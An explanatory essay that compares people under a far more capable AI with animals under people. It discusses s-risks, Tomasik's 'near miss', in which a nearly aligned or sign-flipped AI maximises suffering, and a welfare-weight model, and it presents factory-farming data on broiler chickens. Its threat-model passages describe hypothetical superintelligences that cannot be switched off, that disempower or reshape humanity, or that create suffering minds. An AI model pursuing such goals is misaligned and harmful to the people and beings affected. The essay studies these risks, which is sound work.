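# Human treatment of animals as an analogy for AI that is partly concerned with people

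## Why writers on AI risk compare people with farm animals

Writers on AI risk often compare the position of people under a far more capable AI with that of animals under people. Most use the comparison as a warning about power. It also raises the narrower and less discussed question of whether an AI that takes an interest in people could be worse for them than one that takes none. People are very interested in chickens, so they breed them, feed them and keep very large numbers of them in sheds. They have no interest in most beetle species and don't farm them, though they do clear the beetles' forests for farmland. If that contrast carries over to AI, an AI whose makers had nearly succeeded in teaching it to care about humanity might do more harm than one whose makers had not tried.

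### Alignment, superintelligence and s-risk

In the simplest sense, an aligned AI is one that tries to do what people want it to do. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on building such systems, gave this definition in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, and called the property intent alignment. Because the definition is about what the system tries to do, a system that makes mistakes can still be aligned. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers meant it to have.

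That definition doesn't specify how large the difference is. An AI that wants only to make paperclips, the field's stock example, is misaligned, and so is one that wants people to be happy but has a slightly wrong idea of what happiness is. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, a guest post for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that partial alignment could leave humanity alive but without power.

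Superintelligence means an AI that is much smarter than people and better than them at almost everything. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who spent decades developing the neural networks behind current AI, described it that way in *Godfather of AI* (2025), an interview for The Diary Of A CEO. He thought it might arrive within twenty years but might take fifty. People can usually deal with a machine's badly chosen goal by noticing the trouble and switching the machine off. Hinton thinks they could not stop a superintelligence that wanted to be rid of them, so what happened to people would depend on what it wanted.

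Writers on s-risks, or suffering risks, use farm animals as a small-scale model of such risks. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. It cites estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would far exceed that of every atrocity and plague in history. According to *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018), animal agriculture does not qualify as an s-risk, because an s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

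Sotala and Gloor argue that human extinction need not be the worst outcome of an AI catastrophe, although most discussion treats it that way. They begin by observing that many people think some lives are worse than death. In one survey they cite, a majority of hospital patients with severe illness rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor note that the patients were judging these conditions in advance, and people who live with them may think differently. A civilisation's future could also be worse than its extinction. If a mostly happy life scores +1, a mostly unhappy life −1 and never existing 0, an empty world totals 0, while a world of four billion happy people and six billion unhappy ones totals −2 billion and so ranks below it.

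The scoring is crude because it gives the same −1 to a dreary life and to a life of torture, which makes the worst worlds look milder than they are. It also assumes that lives can be added up, and someone who thinks human survival matters apart from how the lives go will reject the ranking. Sotala and Gloor concede that classical utilitarians, who do add lives up, might accept enormous suffering in exchange for even greater happiness. But few of these assumptions are needed for the weaker conclusion that human survival does not in itself make an outcome good, and makes some outcomes worse.

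In his 2017 talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Max Daniel told an audience of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, that a chicken in a battery cage has a life so bad that it would be better not to bring it into existence. The s-risks he described combine suffering that severe with far more victims. The Center on Long-Term Risk exists to prevent s-risks, and its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* rates the worst ones as much less likely than human extinction.

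### The near miss

A future can hold suffering on this scale only if something fills it with beings that can suffer. An AI aimed at human values would have a reason to create them, because human values are largely about living, feeling creatures, while a paperclip-making AI has no obvious reason to. Brian Tomasik described the resulting risk, called a near miss, in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In a near miss, the makers of an AI get alignment almost right, and the remaining error causes great suffering.

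In the cruder of Tomasik's two examples, an AI contains a perfect representation of everything humanity values, a function V that assigns higher numbers to better worlds, and its makers tell it to maximise V. A stray cosmic ray then flips a sign in its memory, so the AI maximises −V instead and builds the worst world that humans could describe. The more exactly the makers specified V, the worse the result, because a vaguer function would have given the AI less information about what people hate. Tomasik calls this a toy example and suggests error-correcting memory to guard against cosmic rays, and having several teams write the function independently to guard against human error, which is more likely.

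He also gives a real example. When John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, received a fraudulent email asking him to change his password, a member of the campaign's IT staff meant to reply that the email was illegitimate but typed "legitimate". The attackers got in, though either the intended reply or a meaningless one would have kept them out.

In the other example, people ask the AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. It tries, but its notion of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. There would be vastly less suffering per mind than in the flipped-sign case, because the AI is not aiming at suffering, but the suffering would still be everywhere. This example is closer to farming, where pain is also a by-product of something people want.

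Tomasik then argues that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more work on alignment. He borrows the shape from the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no tax at a rate of 0 per cent, none at 100 per cent, and the most somewhere in between. With no alignment research, nobody has pointed the AI towards human values, so it ends up with some goal like paperclips and the risk of *almost* hitting those values is basically zero. With perfect research, the AI hits them and the risk is zero again. The risk peaks somewhere between, where research gets alignment only partly right.

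The argument is sound but limited. If the risk is about nil at both ends and positive anywhere in the middle, it must peak somewhere, but the peak could be one in ten or one in a billion. Tomasik offers no figures. He also does not claim to know which side of the peak the world is on, which determines whether a little more research makes a near miss more or less likely. The horizontal axis combines very different kinds of work, and Tomasik thinks that research aimed specifically at avoiding near misses would do more than raising or lowering the total amount of research.

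The vertical axis leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik doubts that near-miss AIs are clearly worse overall than paperclip makers. Daniel describes how a paperclip maker could cause suffering by running simulations of sentient minds to learn how to make more paperclips.

Even a small probability of a sign flip could matter, as a short calculation by Tomasik shows. Let M be the most suffering that anyone could create in the reachable universe, and suppose that by default the future would hold a millionth of that. If people build a concern about suffering into an AI and it works perfectly, it can prevent at most 0.000001 × M. If there is a probability p that the sign flips and the AI maximizes suffering instead, the same concern adds p × M on average. It therefore does more harm than good on average once p is greater than one in a million. The same risk matters much less for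 an AI meant to make paperclips, because a flip could only remove the few paperclips that the future would otherwise contain, while success could add a great many. The result for suffering depends on the figure of a millionth, which Tomasik chose for illustration. If the default future held a hundredth of the possible suffering, the probability of a flip would have to be above one in a hundred, which is much less plausible for an error that is so simple to guard against. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and declines to draw a firm conclusion from it.

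The essay uses animals as an example of a near miss that has already happened. Some Buddhists earn merit by buying captive animals and setting them free. Tomasik quotes reports that religious groups order birds in bulk from dealers, and that hunters wait nearby to catch the freed birds and sell them again. Birds suffer and die in the process, and the trade would not exist if no one cared about them. Tomasik adds that human concern for animals presumably prevents more suffering than it causes at present, so he does not offer the birds as a typical case.

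### What the animals are supposed to prove

Hinton's use of the comparison is the best known and has the least to do with near misses. He had distinguished the danger of people misusing AI from the danger of an AI becoming very capable and deciding that it does not need people. He said that anyone who wants to know what life is like "when you're not the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". The interviewer, Steven Bartlett, suggested the gap between himself and his French bulldog, who has no idea where he goes in the morning, and Hinton agreed that the gap between people and AI would be like that. The only case Hinton could name of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, which he attributed to evolution making mothers unable to bear the sound of crying. He concluded that people must find a way to make an AI never want to harm them.

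Hinton's comparison with chickens is about who decides. He did not ask whether chickens would be better off if people had no use for them, and chickens are an odd comparison for a danger he mostly describes as being wiped out, since people keep chickens in existence because they want them. Nate Soares discusses the same difficulty with cows in *But why would the AI kill us*, an essay on why an AI that cared nothing for people would destroy them. He responds to the objection that humans have not killed all the cows by pointing out that the number of horses fell dramatically once there were cars. He argues that cows survive partly because people cannot yet take them apart and make something more useful. An animal's usefulness therefore keeps its species going but does not determine what sort of life it gets.

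Writers on s-risks use the comparison for a different purpose, to show that vast suffering does not require malice. Daniel expected his audience to object that only an evil agent would cause suffering on this scale and that such agents are rare. He agreed that they are rare, but replied that suffering can also arise by accident or in a conflict between agents who do not value it. Factory farming is the standard evidence. Baumann (2017) describes it as the result of economic incentives and technical feasibility, "not of human malice or bad intentions", since most people dislike animal suffering and simply want cheap, tasty food. He classifies such suffering as incidental, meaning that the agent either is indifferent to it or would prefer to avoid it but is unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices. He includes suffering caused by experiments in the same category, and suggests that an advanced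 AI might run large numbers of simulated minds to learn more about human psychology.

The comparison answers the objection about villains, because one clear case is enough to show that powerful agents can behave this way. It doesn't show how often they do. The number of writers who make the comparison shouldn't count for much either, since Sotala, Gloor and Daniel all worked at the Foundational Research Institute, and Tomasik thanks both Gloor and Baumann for shaping his essay.

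Baumann writes that "technological capacity plus indifference" is enough to cause enormous suffering, and by indifference he means not caring whether the animals suffer. But farming also depends on people wanting meat and eggs. Without that demand, people could have the same technology and the same lack of concern, and the animals would not be farmed. The comparison with farming therefore supports a claim about agents who need a creature for something and give little or no weight to its welfare, which is different from having no interest in the creature at all.

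Christiano, by contrast, has used cows as a reason for a little hope, because people care slightly about what cows want and a powerful AI might care slightly about people. People still keep cows on farms despite that slight care, so his observation and the s-risk writers' can both be true.

A separate question is whether an AI that faithfully carried out human wishes would go on harming animals. Here the comparison does not put anyone in the animals' place. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026) address this question in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, where they list the expansion of factory farming among the dangers of AI aligned with flawed human values.

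## Indifference, use, regard and welfare weight

A farmer who is indifferent in Baumann's sense still buys, feeds and protects a hen because he wants her eggs. A builder who digs foundations through an ants' nest is indifferent in a fuller sense, because nothing he wants depends on the ants. The question about AI concerns the difference between these two attitudes, so they need separate names.

### What an agent maximises

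Economists who study altruism treat concern for others as a number inside a sum, and the method extends easily to hens. Suppose an agent compares its options and picks the one with the highest value of

U = G + R + w × W

G measures how well the option serves the agent's own ends, such as eggs, houses, data or paperclips. R is the value the agent puts on features of other beings, such as a dog's looks or company, or the survival of a species. W measures how well those beings' lives go for them. The welfare weight, w, is how much the agent would give up elsewhere in the sum to raise W by one unit.

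The idea of a partial weight goes back at least to Edgeworth (1881), who observed in *Mathematical Psychics* that between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian there could be any number of people for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". Espinosa and Treich (2020), in *Animal welfare*, apply such a weight to animals. They imagine a planner who adds up what people gain from eating animals and what the animals' lives are worth to the animals, with a weight on the animals from 0, where they count for nothing, to 1, where they count as much as people. They note that the same sum can describe a single consumer who cares about animals.

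A weight can also be negative. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, calls a player altruistic, selfish or spiteful according to whether the weight on other players' payoffs is above, at or below zero. He fitted the weights to an experiment in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts what is left or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. A player with a weight of zero should accept any offer, but real players rejected many stingy ones, giving up money themselves to deprive the other player. To explain the results, Levine had to let a player's weight depend partly on how generous the player believed the opponent to be. Hens can't influence a farmer's weight in this way, so a fixed w is enough for them.

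Regard needs its own term because an agent can value something about a being without valuing how its life goes. Use doesn't need one because G already covers it. The hen counts in G only as the cheapest way of getting eggs, and she stops counting once there is a cheaper way. An agent is indifferent to a being when G requires nothing from it and both R and w are zero for it. A farmer who uses the hen but has w = 0 is therefore indifferent to her welfare but not to her. Partial concern means use or regard together with a w that is zero or small, and hostility means a w below zero. In Tomasik's story of the cosmic ray, the accident turns a large positive w into a large negative one.

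A farmer who gives his hens' welfare no weight (w = 0) may still look after them well. In his lecture *Animal welfare*, the agricultural economist McInerney (2002) classes farm animals as capital, a resource like land or labour whose value depends on what people get out of it. He remarks that people say they treat sick animals for the animals' good but do it for their own benefit, which is why they leave some diseases untreated. Good care is therefore weak evidence of a positive w. Care that costs the farmer more than it earns him would be better evidence.

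### Sorting six animals

| Being | What people want | Relation | Welfare weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants on a building site | A house | Indifference | Zero |
| Hen | Eggs or meat | Use | Zero or small |
| Laboratory mouse | Data | Use | Usually small |
| Pug | Company and a flat face | Regard | Often large for one's own dog |
| Fighting bull | A brave, dangerous opponent | Use and regard | Small or zero; perhaps negative for some spectators |
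| Giant panda | The survival of the species | Regard | Varies, and often gives way to the species |

The mouse is harder to classify than the hen, because some experiments require it to suffer. A scientist testing a painkiller needs an animal in pain, so he uses the pain itself rather than causing it as a by-product. He still isn't hostile to the mouse, since he would gladly switch to a dish of cells if it gave him the same data.

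The same thought experiment helps with the bull. People pay to watch it charge and be brave, and breeders select for those traits. Suppose a spectator learned that the bull could feel nothing. If he enjoyed the afternoon just as much, his weight on the bull's welfare would be zero or positive, whatever the spectacle looks like from outside. If the news spoiled it for him, one explanation is a negative weight. Another is regard, since he may have come to see real courage, which a bull without feelings can't show.

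Regard and welfare weight can conflict in the same person, as they do in some pug owners. An owner who pays for an operation to help his pug breathe has a large w for that dog. But he chose the breed for the flat face that obstructs its breathing, and demand from buyers like him keeps breeders producing such dogs. His welfare weight takes effect only after he owns a dog, when his regard has already influenced which dogs are bred.

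A conservationist's regard is for the panda as a species. That gives him a reason to keep each panda healthy enough to breed, but no further reason to make it content. In wild habitats, this kind of regard can conflict directly with concern for the animals' welfare. In an invented case from Tomasik's essay on the Reducing Suffering website, Anthony, an animal advocate, spreads compassion for animals in the hope that more people will protect them and their environment. One of his converts, Briana, concludes that wild animals mostly suffer and campaigns to shrink their habitat. She gives their welfare a heavy weight and doesn't share his attachment to wild nature.

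Rats in a grain store fit none of these rows. The farmer has no use for them, and he poisons them deliberately. But he would be equally happy if they left by themselves, so his w may be exactly zero. McInerney notes that people give very little consideration to the welfare of animals with a negative economic value. He ranks pets highest and farm animals some way below them, which suggests that w tends to rise with an animal's value to people.

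### Counting suffering

Total suffering is the number of beings multiplied by how long each suffers and by how severe the suffering is. If some suffer more than others, the total is the sum of the products for each group.

An agent with an interest in a kind of being can increase how many of them suffer, for how long and how badly. It can breed more of them, keep them alive in a condition that would otherwise have killed them, and make each day worse by confining them or changing their bodies, for example so that they grow too fast for their legs to support them. An indifferent agent has no reason to do any of this or to replace the beings it kills, though it may still do great harm if enough of them happen to be in its way.

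People's interest in an animal can also reduce its suffering, as McInerney argues with a simple curve of an animal's welfare against its productivity. Giving a wild animal food, shelter and protection from predators at first improves both. Past a certain point, farmers can get more out of the animal only by making its life worse, and a competitive market gives them a reason to do so. At the far end of the curve, the animal is under so much stress that it dies and the system collapses. The curve is conceptual, so it does not show where any real farm lies.

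The number of beings can rise even when people want no more than before. Espinosa and Treich consider people replacing pork with the same amount of chicken. It takes many chickens to replace one pig, so many more animals live under farm conditions. In their model, this has the same effect as multiplying the weight on the animals' welfare by the number of chickens needed to replace one pig.

Severity is by far the hardest factor to measure. Welfare Footprint, a research group that estimates how much pain farm animals experience, records how intense each experience is, how long it lasts and what proportion of the animals have it. It sorts pain into four categories (annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating) and totals the time animals spend in each. It doesn't combine the four totals because nobody has established how many hours of hurtful pain are as bad as one hour of excruciating pain.

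One of Welfare Footprint's own comparisons shows how much depends on that missing number. The group estimates that electrical stunning, at a setting chosen to protect the carcass, causes the average chicken about 70 seconds of excruciating pain at slaughter. It estimates that lameness causes the average fast-growing chicken about 193,000 seconds of disabling pain, or more than two days. On these two figures alone, stunning is worse only if excruciating pain is at least about 3,000 times as bad as disabling pain. The multiplication rule is safe for comparing pains of similar severity, but any total that mixes very different severities depends on a judgement about how to convert between them.

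### An invented farm

Every figure in this example is invented, and all the pain and distress in it is equally severe, so suffering comes down to bird-days.

A developer clears a wood where 1,000 birds live. Each bird has one day of distress and then settles somewhere else, for a total of 1,000 bird-days. A farmer rears 100,000 birds a year, and each has 10 days of pain, for a total of 1,000,000 bird-days a year. The farm causes a thousand times as much suffering as the clearance in its first year, and ten thousand times as much over ten years, because the clearance happens only once.

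Each bird is worth 4 units to the farmer. W falls by one for each day of pain, so w is the amount he would pay to spare one bird one day of it. He can adopt a reform that costs 1 unit per bird and halves the pain from 10 days to 5. His gain per bird, counting his concern for the birds, is 4 − 10w without the reform and 3 − 5w with it.

| w | Gain per bird, no reform | Gain per bird, with reform | What the farmer does | Bird-days a year |
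|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | Farms as before | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.5 | Farms as before | 1,000,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | Reforms | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Reforms | 500,000 |
| 0.7 | −3 | −0.5 | Stops farming | 0 |

The two gains are equal at w = 0.2, and above that he reforms. With the reform in place, his gain reaches zero at w = 0.6, and above that he closes the farm. A farmer reduces his birds' pain only when the amount he gives up per day of pain removed is less than his w. The reform removes 5 days of pain for 1 unit, or 0.2 per day. Closing the farm removes the other 5 days for the remaining 3 units, or 0.6 per day.

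A farmer with w = 0.1 does care about his birds and would honestly say so, and each bird's pain takes a full unit off his gain. Yet he behaves exactly like a farmer with w = 0, so his birds have the same lives. He is one of the people Baumann describes, who would prefer to avoid the suffering but won't pay what that costs. If the same reform cost 0.4 units per bird, or 0.08 per day of pain avoided, he would adopt it, while the farmer with w = 0 would still refuse.

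None of these weights has to be close to full concern. If the farmer would pay 20 units to avoid a day of the same pain, then counting a bird's pain as equal to his own would mean w = 20. The farm closes at 3 per cent of that. The threshold is this low because each bird brings in little money relative to the pain it suffers, and it would be higher for a more valuable animal.

Now suppose the reform attracts customers. Each bird suffers half as much, so total suffering exceeds the original 1,000,000 bird-days only if the flock more than doubles, to over 200,000. At 250,000 birds it would be 1,250,000. The farmer's welfare weight makes little difference here. Once sales rise by more than a third, the reform pays even at w = 0, since 3 units on each of 133,334 birds is more than 4 on each of 100,000. A purely self-interested farmer who adopts the reform therefore reduces total suffering if sales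 rise by between a third and double, and increases it if they more than double.

A doubling would be hard to achieve. Some people who had stopped eating chicken because of the birds' pain would start again, but this could at most restore the flock to the size it would have had if nobody had worried about the pain. For the flock to grow beyond that, the reform would also have to add something else that buyers want, such as better flavour. Espinosa and Treich exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that better conditions raise the cost of meat but not its perceived quality, an assumption they admit is unrealistic.

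A substitute can make a small weight matter a lot. Suppose the farmer could grow a crop on the same land that brings in 3.5 units for each bird it replaces. The farmer with w = 0 keeps his birds, because 4 is more than 3.5. The farmer with w = 0.1 values a bird at only 3, so he switches, as would anyone with a weight above 0.05, and a million bird-days a year disappear. If the crop brought in more than 4 units, even the farmer with w = 0 would switch, and he would then be as indifferent to chickens as the builder is to ants.

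Regard makes it harder for the farmer's concern about his birds' pain to end the farm. Suppose he is so fond of his rare breed that each bird is worth 3 extra units to him simply for being there, though his fondness doesn't improve the birds' lives. The crop doesn't provide that extra value, so he now needs a w above 0.5 to switch to it, ten times as much as before. Without the crop, he would keep farming the birds until his w reached 1.2 instead of 0.6.

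### Whether a little more concern can do harm

In the table, suffering never goes up as w goes up. More generally, if an agent's options stay fixed, raising the weight it gives to other beings never makes them worse off. Suppose the agent picks option A at a low weight and option B at a higher one. Let D be how much better B is than A for the other beings, and let C be how much the agent loses on everything else by taking B. The agent preferred A at the low weight, so C is at least the low weight times D. It preferred B at the higher weight, so C is at most the higher weight times D. Both can be true only if D is zero or positive, which means B is at least as good for the other beings as A.

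So if nothing else about the agent changes, a small positive w is never worse for them than w = 0. When partial concern is worse than indifference, the harm must come from the use or the regard that goes with it.

The proof assumes that nobody else reacts. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) studies what happens when everyone in a group gives the others' payoffs more weight. It finds that concern is sure to help only if each person's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. Otherwise, people who care mildly about each other can all end up worse off than egoists would. This paradox requires an unstable equilibrium. In a stable one, a gradual increase in mutual concern leaves the payoffs the same or improves them. However, the paradox doesn't require a very exotic setting. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts, 2006) finds that people who care somewhat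 about others, but more about themselves, can produce less total welfare than selfish people even when they have no trouble coordinating.

On the invented farm, a farmer whose w has risen to 0.7 closes a reformed business that caused 500,000 bird-days a year. If a rival with w = 0 takes over all his customers and rears the birds in the old way, the total rises to 1,000,000. A farmer who expected this and counted the rival's birds as well as his own would stay in business.

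The proof is also about W, the beings' total welfare, and an agent that cares about W may want more beings if their lives are good on balance. Espinosa and Treich show that a planner who gives animals more weight always provides better conditions, but raises more animals only if their lives are worth living. In one of their worked examples, the best number of animals is about 4.3, in arbitrary units, when the weight is 0.1. It falls to 2.7 at a weight of 0.37, where the animals' lives are exactly neutral, then rises to 5.6 at a weight of 0.8. If each of those animals still has a few bad days, total suffering can grow while total welfare improves. For someone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness, a large w can therefore be a danger in itself. Tomasik's AI that fills the universe with not quite happy minds starts with this sort of wish for more beings with good lives.

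Finally, an agent has to give weight to people's actual welfare, not to something that resembles it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish an AI that has fully absorbed human values but gives them a low weight from one that has absorbed only some of them, and they expect the low weight to do people little good in the second case. Their example is an AI with a drive rather like a conservationist's, which preserves humanity after editing it to suit the AI's taste, much as people might edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature if they could. Such an AI has plenty of regard for people but gives their welfare no weight (w = 0).

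They also imagine an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish that fit within a small budget, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might instead keep people apart for their safety and let them ruin their own lives one at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, since they doubt a real superintelligence would care about people even this much.

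## Farm animals

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly eleven for every person alive. The figure comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), a yearly compilation of data from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. The total grew by 1.85 per cent in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks were second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The count excludes animals that die of disease or injury before they reach a slaughterhouse.

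Far fewer farmed land animals are alive at any one moment than are killed in a year, because chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks. *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) puts the number alive at about 31 billion land animals and between 39 and 216 billion fish.

The range for fish is so wide because governments record farmed fish by the tonne. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) divides the tonnage by the estimated weight of one fish at killing. Mood and colleagues looked up these weights on the internet for each species and country where they could. They estimated that 124 billion fish (range 78 to 171 billion) were killed in 2019, nine times the number in 1990. Fishcount, the organisation Mood works with, has since estimated 133 billion for 2022, and 630 billion farmed crustaceans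 such as shrimps. Both figures leave out the many animals that die while growing.

There is no agreed definition of a factory farm, so estimates of how many animals live on one rely mostly on farm size. The Sentience Institute combined figures for animals per farm from the US agricultural census with the environmental regulator's definition of a concentrated animal feeding operation, which is a farm that confines animals for at least 45 days a year and holds more than a set number. It estimated that 99 per cent of American farm animals live on factory farms, including over 99.9 per cent of meat chickens and 74.9 per cent of cows. Hannah Ritchie notes in Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) that the definition doesn't measure how much space each animal gets, though she doubts that many farms of this size give animals much room.

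The world estimate is less certain. It puts 74 per cent of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion alive at a time, in factory farms, but relies heavily on Worldwatch Institute numbers whose method Anthis and Anthis call unclear. Including virtually all farmed fish raises the share above 90 per cent, though there is little data on conditions in fish farms. World Animal Protection's *Factory Farming* (2025) gives a figure of 76 billion factory-farmed land animals in 2020, which would be nearly all of those slaughtered that year. Part of the gap between the two shares of land animals may arise because the second covers a whole year instead of one day. An annual count gives more weight to meat chickens, since several flocks pass through a shed each year, and they are the animals most likely to live in intensive conditions.

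### How cheap chicken comes to hurt

A chicken can suffer without anyone from breeder to shopper wanting it to. Feed makes up about 70 per cent of the variable costs of raising chickens for meat, according to *Transcriptional analysis of liver from chickens* (2018), so the most profitable bird is the one that turns feed into meat fastest. American breeders began competing in earnest to produce such birds in 1945, in a contest called the Chicken of Tomorrow. Its winning lines became the first commercial broilers, the industry's name for chickens bred for meat.

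In an experiment published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues at the University of Alberta measured how much breeding had changed chickens. They raised three strains on the same modern feed: one that had not been selected for growth since 1957, one that had not been selected since 1978, and a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days the birds averaged 905 grams, 1,808 grams and 4,202 grams. The 2005 bird needed 1.9 kg of feed for each kilogram it gained, and the 1957 bird needed 2.9 kg. The birds ate the same feed and lived in the same building, so the difference came almost entirely from their genes. The feed suited the newest bird best, which may have exaggerated the gap a little, but *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) describes an older comparison with similar results, in which a 2001 bird weighed 2.67 kg at 42 days and a 1957 bird weighed 0.54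 kg.

Growth has continued since. The table uses American industry averages from the National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present*, converted to kilograms, with daily gain calculated from weight and age.

| Year | Age at slaughter (days) | Live weight (kg) | Gain per day (g) | Feed per kg of live weight (kg) | Died before slaughter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 112 | 1.13 | 10 | 4.7 | 18 |
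| 1955 | 70 | 1.39 | 20 | 3.0 | 7 |
| 1985 | 49 | 1.90 | 39 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 2005 | 48 | 2.44 | 51 | 1.95 | 4 |
| 2013 | 47 | 2.69 | 57 | 1.88 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 47.4 | 2.98 | 63 | 1.69 | 5.93 |

The average American broiler now grows about a quarter faster than it did in 2005. According to USDA's *Weekly Young Chickens Slaughtered Under Federal Inspection* (2025), American plants killed 175 million young chickens in one week of September 2025. The birds weighed 3.1 kg on average, and the heaviest 30 per cent averaged 4.2 kg.

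As the last column of the table shows, a chicken's chance of surviving to slaughter improved for most of the century, because better feed, housing and medicine kept more birds alive and farmers earn nothing from a bird that dies before slaughter. Since 2013, however, the death rate has risen by 60 per cent. At the present rates of death and slaughter, about 11 million American broilers die on farms every week. Heavier birds, new diseases and a move away from antibiotics could each have contributed to the rise, but the figures don't separate the causes.

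Fast growth harms these birds mostly because their breast muscle has outgrown their legs, heart and lungs. In a strain that breeders haven't selected since the 1950s, breast muscle makes up about 9 per cent of body mass at five weeks, compared with nearly 18 per cent in one modern strain, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* (2026). Fast-growing birds are more prone to lameness, sudden death and ascites, in which the heart can't pump enough blood through the lungs and begins to fail, and fluid collects in the belly. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* attributes ascites to muscles needing more oxygen than the heart and lungs can supply. Fast growth doesn't make heart failure inevitable, according to the cardiovascular review.

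Breeders can also select against some of these problems. *Characterising the Influence of Genetics on Breast Muscle Myopathies in Broiler Chickens* describes an experiment in which birds two years further along in a breeding programme had 18.4 per cent less wooden breast, a disorder that hardens the muscle, and 2.4 per cent more breast meat. Wooden breast spoils meat, so a company has a commercial reason to get rid of it. Lameness that sets in a few days before slaughter costs the company much less. A breeder who gives chickens' welfare no weight will therefore start by removing the defects that cost the most, and may never remove the rest.

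The parents of meat chickens carry the same genes for growth as their offspring, but they have to live for more than a year to produce eggs, and they would become too heavy to breed well if they ate as much as they wanted. Farmers therefore ration their feed, which leaves the birds hungry. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* (2025) reports that the rationing has become stricter as the birds' capacity for growth has increased.

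Farmers crowd chickens because a shed costs nearly the same to build and light whether it holds 20,000 birds or 30,000. Each extra bird makes the others grow a little less well, but the farmer keeps adding birds until that loss is as large as what the extra bird brings in. The birds begin to suffer from crowding well before that point. European Union law allows up to 42 kg of chicken per square metre if the farm meets certain conditions. At that density, a 2.5 kg bird has about 600 square centimetres, slightly less than a sheet of A4 paper.

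Crowding then leads farmers to mutilate animals. Hens kept in large groups in barren housing peck one another, sometimes to death, so farmers cut off the tips of their beaks. Pigs with nothing to root in bite one another's tails, so farmers cut off the tails. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* describes cutting piglets' tails and castrating them without anaesthetic as common practice, along with taking newborn calves from their mothers. Farmers may see beak trimming as a kindness because it prevents injuries, but it also lets them keep the crowding that caused the pecking.

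Hens bred for eggs have different health problems. A modern hen lays around 300 eggs a year, while her wild ancestors laid about a dozen. She draws calcium from her bones to make the shells, and many hens break their breastbones. Male chicks of these breeds lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be raised profitably for meat, so hatcheries in most countries kill them on the day they hatch.

Competition also discourages farmers from treating their birds better. A farmer who gives his birds more room or buys a slower-growing breed has higher costs than his neighbour but sells much the same meat, so he loses money unless customers can see the difference and will pay for it. In the United States he may not have the choice, because large companies own the birds, choose the breed, supply the feed, and pay contract farmers partly according to how efficiently they raise their flocks compared with other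 farmers nearby.

### More chickens, fewer days each

Fast growth increases some parts of the total suffering and reduces others. Larger birds mean that fewer are needed for a given amount of meat, and a bird that reaches its weight in seven weeks has less time to suffer than one that takes ten. If people had wanted only a fixed amount of chicken, seventy years of breeding would have made each bird's life worse but sharply reduced the number of birds.

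But people ate more chicken. American poultry prices rose half as fast as prices in general between 1960 and 2004, and the average American ate 9.4 kg of chicken in 1950 and 39.2 kg in 2005. Based on these amounts and the industry's data on the birds' weights and ages, the average American accounted for roughly 2.4 times as many chickens in 2005 as in 1950, and 1.6 times as many days of chicken life. Both estimates are slightly too high because they assume that the edible share of a bird stayed the same, when it rose. Lower relative prices were probably not the only reason people ate more, since companies also began selling chicken cut up and ready to cook. Still, consumption grew by more than enough to offset the larger birds and shorter lives, and the chickens' bodies worked less well than before.

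### Estimating hours of pain

Two older studies illustrate the evidence on how much worse those days are. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Toby Knowles and colleagues had assessors watch 51,000 birds walk on British farms at about 40 days old. They found that 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk at all. A bird may walk badly because it is top-heavy rather than because it is in pain. To test for pain, Danbury and colleagues (2000) offered lame and healthy broilers a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. The lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than the healthy ones, and the lamer they were, the more of it they ate.

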